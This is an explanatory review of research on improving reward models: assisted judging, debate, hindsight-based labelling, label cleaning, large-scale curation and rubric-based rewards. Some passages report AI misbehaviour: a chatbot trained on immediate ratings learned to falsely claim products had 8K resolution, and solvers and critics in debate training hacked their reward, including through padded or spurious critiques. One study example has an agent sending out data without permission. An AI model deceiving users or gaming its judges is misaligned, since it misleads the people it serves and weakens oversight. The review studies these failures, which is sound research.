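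Two other pairs of models gained nothing. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked the solution much less often when a critic was present, and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule.

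### Debate before a judge

A single critic can mislead a judge who has no way to check its claims. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The study mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

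| Judge | Accuracy with no help | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The unassisted judges saw only the question and the two possible answers, so the 28-point gain that human judges got from debate includes the benefit of learning what happened in the story. The 10-point gain over consultancy better measures what the opposing side adds. Khan and colleagues also selected the most persuasive of several arguments. When the judge was a model, this made its judgements more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. That is encouraging for debate because training would also favour persuasive arguments.

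The result depended on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could have invented a different story, and the judge could not have known. The debaters also had more information than the judges but not necessarily more skill. An expert on a difficult proof may have no short quotation that settles the matter.

More recent studies have found that debate still helps people, though the effects vary. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3. Language models that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

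In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges gave their opinion before the debate, so researchers could separate what the judges learned from what they already believed. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for the paper's claim that the benefit carries over. Results for model judges were mixed. In one condition, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance.

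### Judging after the consequences

Some answers are hard to judge because their quality depends on what happens next. For example, a shopper may be happy with a chatbot's advice on which television to buy, then be disappointed when the television arrives. If labelers rate the conversation immediately, a model can earn high ratings by raising their expectations.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing labelers a simulated outcome before they judged an answer. They built a shop in which the customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about the products. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when the cheapest cost $300 would score 0.75.

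A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and supplied the preference labels. For one version of the chatbot, it compared conversations immediately. For the other, it first learned whether the purchase met its requirement. When researchers trained on the immediate labels, satisfaction rose while the customer's true utility fell, and the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers then tested the two versions on 200 people:

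| Result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally at first, so no ordinary satisfaction survey would have found the difference.

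Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as it is independent of what the chatbot says, because exaggeration then can't change the predicted outcome. But an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice. If it assumes that every television lasts ten years, for example, the labels will favour cheap ones that break.

The shop is also an easy case, because the program already contains the information on whether each television has 8K resolution. Predicting the results of medical or career advice is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events may need a more elaborate simulation. The chatbots had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. People evaluated the finished chatbots but did not supply the training labels, and no follow-up appears to have used labels from people.

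### Whether the judge still decides

The main objection to assistance is that the judge may adopt the assistant's opinion. The developer would then be paying for human labels that reflect a model's judgment. The same risk arises when annotators consult a language model on their own initiative while building a dataset.

Average accuracy can hide overreliance on an assistant. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time alone, and the assistant is right 80% of the time. If the person copies the assistant on three-quarters of the questions, whether or not it is right, their accuracy rises to 75%. But on the questions the assistant gets wrong, their accuracy falls from 60% to 15%. Training on these labels would teach the policy the assistant's mistakes. Researchers therefore need to include an unassisted control group and report results separately for questions the assistant got right and wrong.

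*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters who saw a model's judgment along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on the examples the model got wrong. Showing raters two model outputs with contrasting judgments seemed to reduce the problem. This is a reason to prefer debate to a single assistant, because a judge can't defer to both sides.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) later found a milder effect on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. The more effective of two forms of assistance improved people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People still adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time, so assistance gave little help where the developer most needed an independent opinion.

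*Confirmation bias* (2025) also says it is difficult to help people who can see the output of a system they know is usually, but not always, correct. Deferring to such a system is often sensible, so it is hard to train people out of the habit.

Assistance can also mislead in less direct ways. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a rater who first wrote down the correct name with 60% confidence, then dropped it after a second round of assistance. The exchange had given the rater more ways to reach a wrong answer, even though the rater did not copy the model's. In another case, the model split a question into smaller ones and answered each one in the same direction, with 100% confidence. The researchers chose these examples because assistance had an unusually large effect, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

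A test for over-reliance also needs correct labels. In the same study, raters seemed to rely too much on a model that called an AI agent's behaviour suspicious. But when the researchers read the record, they found that the agent had sent out data without permission. The dataset's label apparently recorded whether the agent's secret task had succeeded, so the raters' correct judgments counted as errors.

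Another approach is to use an assistant that misleads on purpose. In the consultancy tests by Khan and colleagues, a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%. People scored 78%, so they did not defer completely, while model judges scored 54%, much closer to full deference. Models may argue badly for answers they would not have chosen, so a deliberately misleading consultant may be easier to resist than one arguing for a wrong answer it would have chosen itself. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the solver defend its own solution and the critic choose a side.

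Researchers can test whether assistance helps people find real problems by planting errors in answers, as contractors did for CriticGPT. To test whether people defer to the assistance, researchers could plant false criticisms of correct answers and count how many people accept them. Researchers know what the planted errors are, but these may differ from natural errors, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge about their inserted bugs.

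### From more accurate judgments to better policies

McAleese and colleagues studied whether critiques make judgments more accurate, and Khan and colleagues studied the same question for debate. Neither group trained a policy on the assisted labels. McAleese and colleagues considered this the ideal test but too expensive. They warned that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which might make the trained policy worse. The hindsight experiments did produce better policies, but a model supplied the labels.

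Debate has now passed a similar test, also without human labelers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy wrote a solution and then criticised it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that called the answer correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The judge never saw the true answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

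Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and held accuracy near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. That gain is small, and keeping accuracy near its peak matters more in practice, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

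The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so slower training could explain some of the delay before reward hacking. With an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique compensated for this. Replies may therefore help during training, even though Elasky and colleagues found that they added nothing when the models were not being trained.

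The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the limit also excluded explanations that might have helped. In a concurrent experiment they describe, by Wells and colleagues (2026), debate training also made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems in that experiment, which the policy had nearly mastered before training. They still expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

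## Experiments that change the preference data or the fit

Developers can also improve a reward model after people have finished judging, by correcting the labels, choosing which labels to use or fitting the model differently. To test such a change, researchers train two reward models that differ only in the labels or the fitting method. They then train a policy on each, from the same starting point and with the same settings, and compare the policies' answers.

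Comparisons between reward models trained on original and cleaned data are easy to confound. Cleaning a dataset usually removes some pairs as well as correcting others, so it also changes the amount of data. If researchers clean the test set in the same way as the training set, the new reward model is also tested on easier questions.

### Relabelling HH-RLHF with GPT-4

Several of these experiments use HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu and colleagues argued that researchers had concentrated on training algorithms and neglected the reliability of the reward models used in place of human judges. The team had GPT-4 compare the answers in about 76,000 of the training pairs, four times each, and kept a pair if GPT-4 made the same choice at least three times. They discarded the other 5%, which were mostly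 ties. GPT-4's choice reversed the original label in 20,938 of the remaining 72,652 pairs, or 29%.

GPT-4 agreed with the original labelers 71% of the time, but this doesn't show that the other 29% of the labels were wrong. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a second person might have reversed nearly as many. Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 different instructions from the labelers, telling it to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, even on pairs that people had judged for only one of them. GPT-4 reversed 38% of the labels kept in the harmlessness test set, compared with 24% in the main helpfulness test set.

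The prompt to GPT-4 also always listed the originally preferred answer first. If GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer, it confirmed too many labels, and if it favoured the second, it reversed too many. Asking the same question four times can't reveal such a bias, because the order of the answers stays the same.

Liu and colleagues tested ten reward models, most of them from earlier research, on the cleaned test sets. Several scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. Beaver-7B agreed with only 25% of the labels in the main helpfulness set. Reversing its scores would have given 75%, so it had learned something relevant to the labels. The problem may lie in its training goal or in how the researchers ran it. Either way, a developer could have seen from a simple accuracy test that the model should not be used unchanged.

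To measure the effect on training, they used four reward models with about 7 billion parameters to train the same policy, Alpaca-7B. Three postgraduates compared the trained policies' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset:

| Reward model | Accuracy on the mixed test set | Policy's wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
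| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

More accurate reward models gave better policies, but not in proportion. Ziya and Pythia differed by 2 points in accuracy but 22 points in wins. The four reward models also came from different developers and had different training data, so the experiment shows that the choice of reward model matters but not what makes one better.

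The proxy scores during training were highest with Beaver, which produced the worst policy, and lowest with Starling, which produced the best. Liu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models caused this mismatch. A simpler explanation is that scores from separate reward models have no common zero or scale, so their averages aren't comparable.

The accuracy figures are partly circular. GPT-4's choices defined the correct answers, and the most accurate reward models, Starling-7B and Starling-34B, came from a family trained on AI feedback, reportedly rankings by GPT-4. If they learned GPT-4's preferences, their accuracy would have been higher even where people disagreed with GPT-4. In the human comparisons, which don't depend on GPT-4's labels, Starling still did as well as Pythia or better, and Beaver still came last. These results support the claim that better reward models give better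 policies, but not the exact size of Starling's lead in accuracy.

In the study's most controlled test, Liu and colleagues used DPO to train two language models on the original labels and again on the cleaned labels, with the other settings unchanged. The cleaned labels raised the average score by 0.3 to 0.8 points on every test set. But Starling-34B supplied the scores, so the same objection applies, and no people compared these policies.

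### Why the labels looked unreliable

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, also cleaned HH-RLHF, but first investigated why labels seemed wrong. They compared each label with the rankings of eight leading reward models. Seven percent of the labels matched none of the eight, and another 19% matched only one to three. Yeh and colleagues considered both groups unreliable. However, the eight models, which included Starling, could share mistakes.

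Three people then re-examined 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement. They could call both answers good or both bad, and they explained each choice. Yeh and colleagues identified six causes of unreliable labels:

- a plain mistake by the original labeler
- a question whose answer depends on personal taste
- different criteria, such as preferring a direct answer or a follow-up question
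- different thresholds for how good or bad an answer has to be
- harmful advice in both answers
- false or irrelevant content in both answers

Plain mistakes were common only where all eight reward models rejected the label. When the majority of the three annotators rejected it too, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes. Even if that rate held for every label the eight models rejected, these mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset. Where the three annotators disagreed with each other, plain mistakes explained only 2% of cases, and differences in taste, criteria or thresholds explained 94%. Reversing those labels would replace one person's defensible preference with another's.

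Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed the labels that received no votes from the reward models. They removed the harmlessness pairs whose labels received one to three votes, because both answers in those pairs were often bad. They kept the rest, including pairs where the choice was a matter of taste. They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on the original dataset and, separately, on the cleaned version, which they named HH-Clean.

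With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained on HH-Clean won or tied on 77% of 100 test prompts and lost on 23%. The loss rate is easier to interpret because it excludes ties. A policy that was no better would have lost as often as it won, so this result is good evidence of an improvement by GPT-4o's standards. Three other training methods gave loss rates of 27–29%. Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on its own version of the test set, so some of the rise may come from easier questions.

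### Dividing the curation between people and models

Both studies cleaned old labels without having people relabel the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human and automatic labelling on a much larger scale. Working at the company Skywork AI, they collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million of them. The process had five main steps:

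1. Language models described each pair by its type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good answer needed. They also wrote a guideline for judging it.
2. People labelled a small share of the pairs with the help of these descriptions, search engines and other language models. They had to make the final decision themselves.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the pairs labelled by people.
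4. For each pair the reward model got wrong, a program retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Language models labelled these, with related human judgments in the prompt as examples.
5. After eight rounds of this, the researchers filtered the remaining millions of pairs automatically. They checked the original labels against language models and two reward models, one of which had learned only from the human judgments.

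The program also retrieved similar pairs for each correct but uncertain prediction: four if the reward model gave the right answer a 60% chance, and one if it gave it 90%. This directed the labelling towards the reward model's weak points.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues say people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, but their other figures imply a much lower number. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000 labels, or 0.4% of the final dataset. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

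To find out which kind of help mattered, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The researchers added each set to the same seed data and trained a new reward model. The seed reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0:

| What annotators could use | Score | Gain over the seed model | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 | – |
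| The same, plus the descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The seed data was already carefully curated, so the 0.4-point gain measures what unassisted labels added to a good dataset, not the total value of human judgment. That gain could be chance, because scores from the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The 3.2 points are well outside that range, though practice could explain some of the difference if the annotators used the full protocol last.

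The benefit probably comes mainly from questions with a checkable answer. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective, and annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Search engines and code tests help with factual claims but not with choosing between a warm tone and a brisk one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences.

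Help from language models could also have made the human labels more like those the models would give. The researchers forbade annotators to rely entirely on a model, but they did not compare the labels on questions the model got right with those on questions it got wrong. Copying a model seems unlikely to explain the gain, because in a related test, filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points. Adding related human judgments to the models' prompts raised it by another 0.9 points.

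Human guidance may become less valuable as models improve. Liu, Zeng and colleagues combined the judgments of all the language models used in the project and scored 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as their best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs (85.8). Some of the language models were added only in the final stage, and the researchers could not afford to label the whole dataset with the strongest ones.

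### Removing the effect of length and style

Careful labelling doesn't stop a reward model from learning to reward length. A developer could subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every extra word, but that would also penalise answers that need to be long.

Another approach is to add pairs that separate style from content. For example, the developer can write a short and a long version of the same answer and label them a tie. If g is the gap between the two scores, the Bradley–Terry loss for a tie is

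$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(g)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-g)$$

If two responses differ only in length and each is labelled as better half the time, the average logistic loss is 0.69 when their reward scores are equal and 0.81 when the scores differ by 1 in either direction, so training reduces the effect of length. Counterfactual data can also pair a plain, correct answer with an elaborate version that contains an error, and label the plain one as better.

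OffsetBias, a dataset that Park and colleagues published in 2024, uses pairs in which the worse answer has a superficial appeal. Liu, Zeng and colleagues included a reward model trained with this dataset in their comparison on RM-Bench, a set of test pairs that varies content and style separately. The table gives the accuracy of five of the reward models they tested:

| Reward model | Correct answer has the more appealing style | Styles match | Wrong answer has the more appealing style |
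|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias, 8 billion parameters | 84% | 73% | 57% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 92% | 80% | 54% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 90% | 78% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 92% | 86% | 70% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97% | 95% | 87% |

The OffsetBias model scored higher than most older reward models when the wrong answer looked better, but not far above chance. A reward model trained only on the OffsetBias pairs averaged 57.9 across the seven benchmarks, while one trained on all the popular public datasets averaged 68.9. Such pairs teach a reward model what to ignore, so they work better as a supplement than as the main source of labels.

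Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute the smaller effect of style on their reward models to the curated data. But all three Skywork models in the table were trained on the same 26 million pairs, and the gap between the first and last columns still ranges from 11 to 36 points, so the language model a reward model starts from must also matter a great deal. In early experiments, the researchers also noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on formatting. If labels contradict each other about content, format may be the most consistent pattern left to learn.

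### Predicting a spread of scores

A different change to the fit addresses disagreement between people. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, used datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. Instead of training on the majority's choice, they trained on the share of annotators who chose each answer. An ordinary reward model can reproduce a split vote only by giving the answers similar scores. A variance-aware reward model predicts an average score r and a spread s for each answer, and gives the chance that someone prefers the first answer as

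$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. In principle, two answers can now have very different average scores and still divide opinion.

Preference labels alone can't determine the scale of these numbers. A gap of 0.35 between two answers' averages, with a spread of 1 for each answer, predicts a 60% preference, and so does a gap of 3.5 with spreads of 10. Fang and colleagues therefore add a rough quality label that places each answer below a lower threshold, between two thresholds, or above the upper one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and the model estimates an 84% chance that an answer exceeds the lower threshold and a 50% chance that it exceeds the upper. The answer's average must then be 1 and its spread 2. They proved that two thresholds are always enough to determine both the average and the spread.

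They trained reward models on four datasets. The table shows the accuracy of three kinds of reward model on two of these datasets, with quality labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column uses real people's votes on chatbot answers:

| Training data | Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% |
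| MultiPref | Average and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| MultiPref | Average and spread, plus quality labels | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Average and spread | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Average and spread, plus quality labels | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Predicting a spread made little difference by itself. Adding the quality labels improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points on RewardBench, but by at most about 1 point on human votes. On MultiPref, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicted those votes best.

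Fang and colleagues credit the improvement to fixing the scale, but their proof doesn't establish this. If every average and spread doubles, the order of the answers stays the same, and only the relative strength of the KL penalty changes. The quality labels also add another model's rating of each answer, which could improve any reward model. A fairer baseline would be a Bradley–Terry model given the same labels, but the main experiments did not include one.

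An external reward model or a language model supplied the quality labels, so the predicted spread may partly measure how hard it is to anticipate those labels rather than human disagreement.

The approach did help in training. Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a policy with 1 billion parameters, and scored the results with a larger "gold" reward model. The policy's gold reward stayed high throughout training with the quality labels, but fell quickly with the spread alone, as it did with a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes. In best-of-n sampling, scoring each answer by the low end of its range worked better than using the high end. This agrees with the earlier experiments on pessimistic ensembles, although here too a model's scores stood in for true quality.

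*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a more flexible version that predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. Unlike a single bell curve, it can represent an answer that 60% of people love and 40% hate. Adding labels of good, normal or bad to this model changed its average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and 0.7 points, depending on model size. Rough quality labels therefore don't reliably give the large gains that Fang and colleagues saw on RewardBench.

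### Refreshing the labels during training

Labels also go out of date as training changes the policy's answers. To refresh them with on-policy data, the developer pauses training, has people compare pairs of new answers, and refits the reward model before continuing.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated the reward model and policy about once a week with new human judgments while collecting HH-RLHF. It also compares two policies trained with equal amounts of preference data, one with only the original comparisons and the other with a mixture of these and comparisons of answers from later, improved models. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

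This is better evidence for fresh labels than a comparison in which the refreshed dataset is also larger. But the mixture was more varied and contained better answers, and either difference could have helped even if the labels had not come from the policy in training.

Fresh comparisons can also be harder to judge. HH-RLHF keeps the helpfulness pairs from this weekly process in a separate test set. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 reversed 45% of the labels they kept in this set, compared with 24% in the main helpfulness set. The four reward models that did best on the main set were 6 to 15 points less accurate on the newer pairs. This is probably because a better policy more often produces two good answers that differ less. Developers may therefore need more labels per pair as the policy improves.

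Careful labelling also takes time. At Skywork's rate of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, 10,000 new comparisons would take three to five weeks, and training would have to pause or continue with an outdated reward model. A developer could use language models for most of the labels and have people label only the pairs on which the models disagree. That would be faster, but it would bring back the risk that the reward model and the language-model judges make the same mistakes.

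Each of Skywork's eight rounds of labelling added pairs on which the reward model was weak. The answers came from existing public datasets rather than from a policy in training, so the rounds don't test this kind of refresh.

### Better labels compared with more labels

Those eight rounds do allow a comparison of quality and quantity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on four versions of an early dataset as it grew:

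| Training data | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with their original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered by language models and a reward model | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding more of the original labels raised the score by 2.2 points. Filtering with human guidance gave a final score 6.8 points higher, with fewer pairs. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the seed model, although simulations had found slow, logarithmic growth. Those simulations used labels of constant quality, whereas the public pairs came from many sources with conflicting standards. The 4-point gain from the third row to the last came from correcting labels and adding data at the same time, so it can't be attributed to either change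 alone.

More data helped once the labels were good. Scores from training on curated data kept rising as the dataset grew, and the largest gains came when automatic filtering added millions of pairs. But a reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early dataset, already scored higher than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Policies trained against the new reward models also improved. A Llama 3.1 policy with 8 billion parameters averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training against Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model reduced this to 31.6, while the new one raised it to 40.9. With a Qwen2.5 policy, the average rose from 40.0 to 45.9 with the earlier reward model and to 52.3 with the new one. These runs changed the quality and quantity of the labels together, so they show that the combination works but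 not how much each change contributed.

These experiments used only existing pairs, so they provide no comparable figure for freshness. To compare label quality, quantity and freshness, a developer could spend equal budgets on careful labels for old answers, a larger number of quick labels for old answers, and careful labels for the current policy's answers. People who supplied none of the labels would then judge the three resulting policies.

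## Training against written criteria and model judges

A preference label records which answer someone chose but not why, so a reward model has to infer the reasons. Developers can instead write the reasons down as criteria and have a language model judge each answer against them. They may then be able to correct a bad reward by editing a criterion rather than collecting thousands of new labels.

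Anthropic tried an early version of training against written criteria in 2022 with Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a list of general principles, and a language model used them to decide which of two answers was less harmful. Those choices replaced human labels in training a reward model, which still reduced the principles to a single learned score. Wang and colleagues point out that this kind of AI feedback trains the policy towards a model's approximation of human values, and that the reward has the same blind spots as that model.

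More recent methods use different criteria for each prompt and turn the judge's marks directly into the reward.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used about 40,000 medical and science questions with reference answers. They gave a strong language model each question and its reference answer, and it wrote a rubric, usually of seven or eight criteria. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

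During training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the simplest version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If c_j is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The score is the share of the available weight that the answer earns. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single grade out of 10. That version did better overall, but it lacks the separate marks that make a rubric easy to inspect.

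One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula puts the full correction at 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

The table below applies a slightly simplified version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A works through the formula and mentions the risks of rapid correction, but then recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B just says to give about 150 mEq for now, because correcting everything at once would be risky.

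| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose should be partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says that the results indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | No |
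| Mentions the risks of rapid correction | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **68%** | **49%** |

Answer A earns the higher reward even though it recommends the dangerous dose and the judge made no mistake. A gets its extra marks for things that a good answer might well contain, and together they outweigh the criterion about the dose, the one thing the doctor needed to know. B would win only if that criterion had a weight above 2.0.

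### Rubrics compared with an overall grade

Gunjal and colleagues tested their policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall grade without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher.

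The rubrics had an advantage over that baseline, because the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer. A smaller experiment makes it possible to separate the two effects. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Judge's instructions | HealthBench score without reference answers | HealthBench score with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
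| Give an overall grade | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Use a rubric written by a model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric alone added 8.1 points, showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8, and doing both added 12. Rubrics written by people scored 34.8%, slightly below model-written rubrics based on reference answers, so the cheaper model-written rubrics were good enough, at least on this test.

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train the policies and to grade them, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from answers that suit this judge. The GPQA result is more trustworthy in this respect because each question has a correct answer. None of the baselines was a reward model fitted to people's choices, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics are better than such a model.

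### Checklists compared with reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions that users had given to chatbots. The model first read several answers of varying quality, then listed the ways an answer could fail. Training with these checklists produced better policies than training with checklists written from the instruction alone.

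The same large model then judged pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter policy. It scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the answer contained a certain word, they included the program's result in the average. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, labelled the answer with the higher weighted average as preferred, and trained the policy with DPO.

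For comparison, they trained the same policy on pairs labelled by two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers meet the constraints in an instruction. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare the answers models give to more general requests.

| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
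|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist policy improved on every benchmark, including a fifth, IFEval, where it gained 0.1 to 2.3 points depending on how strictly the answers were scored. The last two rows are the most informative comparison because the same model did the judging in both. The checklist made that model a much better source of labels, although the programs and the selection of pairs also contributed.

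The title claims more than the results support. The policy trained with Skywork's reward model did better than the checklist-trained one on both general benchmarks, and it still led by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval after a correction for length. Checklists did better on tests of explicit constraints, the kind of requirement they list. But they did poorly on safety, agreeing with 71% of the safety labels in RewardBench, compared with 93% for Skywork, probably because a checklist drawn from a harmful request rewards answers that comply. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training.

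The method is also slow. Judging the answers took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Using five scores per item instead of 25 reduced this to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

### Judges trained to write their own principles

Another option is to train the judge. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt, it writes principles for judging the answers, critiques the answers against them, and grades each answer from 1 to 10. It learns from ordinary preference data, receiving a reward of 1 if it gives the highest grade to the answer labelled as best, and −1 if it doesn't. The reward depends only on which answer gets the highest grade, so the principles the judge writes need not be the real basis for its grades.

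A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM writes different principles on each run, so a developer can add up the grades from several runs. Eight runs turn a 1-to-10 scale into an 8-to-80 scale, which separates close answers more finely. A second model, trained to recognise faulty critiques, helps select which runs to count.

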